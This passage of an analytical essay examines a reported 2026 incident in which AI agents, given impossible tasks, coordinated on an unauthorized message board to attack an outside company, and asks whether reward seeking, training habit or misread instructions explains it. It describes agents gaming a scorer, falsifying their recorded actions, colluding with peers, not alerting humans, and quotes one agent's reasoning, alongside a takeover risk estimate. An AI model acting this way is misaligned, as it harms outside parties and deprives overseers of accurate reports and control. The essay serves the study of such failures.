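Cotra nevertheless considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the hacks known six months earlier. She worries that agents might next establish themselves inside an AI company and recruit more capable successors. She thinks they will probably be able to establish themselves this way within six months, but says these agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term. Her estimate depends on another large jump in what agents attempt.

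We can't infer a general rate of such behavior from the incident. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent joined the attack. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 percent joined. Impossible tasks also remove the main reason to work honestly, since any chance of passing by other means is better than certain failure. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what the same agents would do with a task they could solve.

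### Reward seeking, habit or misread instructions

The agents' interest in the scorer is the best evidence that some models have begun to seek something like reward. They changed their plans to fit what they believed about a scorer they had read about but never seen, which is more than repeating a trick. However, they pursued a passing result on the task, and the transcripts don't show them trying to reach the training process or any reward beyond that result. A score at the end of a task comes one step before the physical signal in the proximal hypothesis.

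Gui prefers to call such behavior a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments that accidentally contained the answer. The experiment tested only finished models, so it couldn't show where the behavior came from. Other sources provide some evidence about training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May 2026, two months before the attack. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking in training among its lessons, along with the risk that persistence amplifies misaligned behavior.

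The agents worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but did not try to falsify their written reasoning, though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. This fits a habit from training, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about it. METR also offers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about ExploitGym.

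Habit and reward seeking are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning could produce either. A narrow habit of passing tests doesn't explain an attack on an outside company well, but a broader habit of exploring the surroundings when a task stalls and using whatever turns up might. Denison and colleagues' experiment showed that milder gaming can generalize to tampering with a model's own reward code, so training need not have rewarded this kind of attack directly.

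The remaining possibility is that the models were trying to follow their instructions and did it badly. In support of this, GPT-5.6 Sol's hacks disappeared when the prompt prohibited them, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI says in its technical report, quoted in a short post by Reece (2026), that agents "rarely 'gave up'" on tasks that seemed impossible. This persistence is useful when a task is difficult but possible.

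But misunderstanding can't explain much of what happened in July. In the samples that METR checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was intended. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Ethical objections only occasionally changed what the agents did, as when one agent vetoed another's plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The results for o3, which often hacked after being told not to, also count against misunderstanding as an explanation.

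Obeying a prohibition doesn't prove good intentions either, because an agent that wants a high score would also stop reading a forbidden folder if it expected the scorer to penalize that. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change what the score depends on while leaving the instructions alone, much as Africa and Ting changed whether a grade set the reward. If passing hidden tests no longer affected the score, a model that searches for them out of habit should keep searching, while a model that seeks the score should look instead for whatever now determines it. The model would have to believe what it was told about the scoring, which may be difficult to arrange. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol already reasons about the evaluation it is in, and the agents in July trusted their own mistaken theory of the scorer for days.
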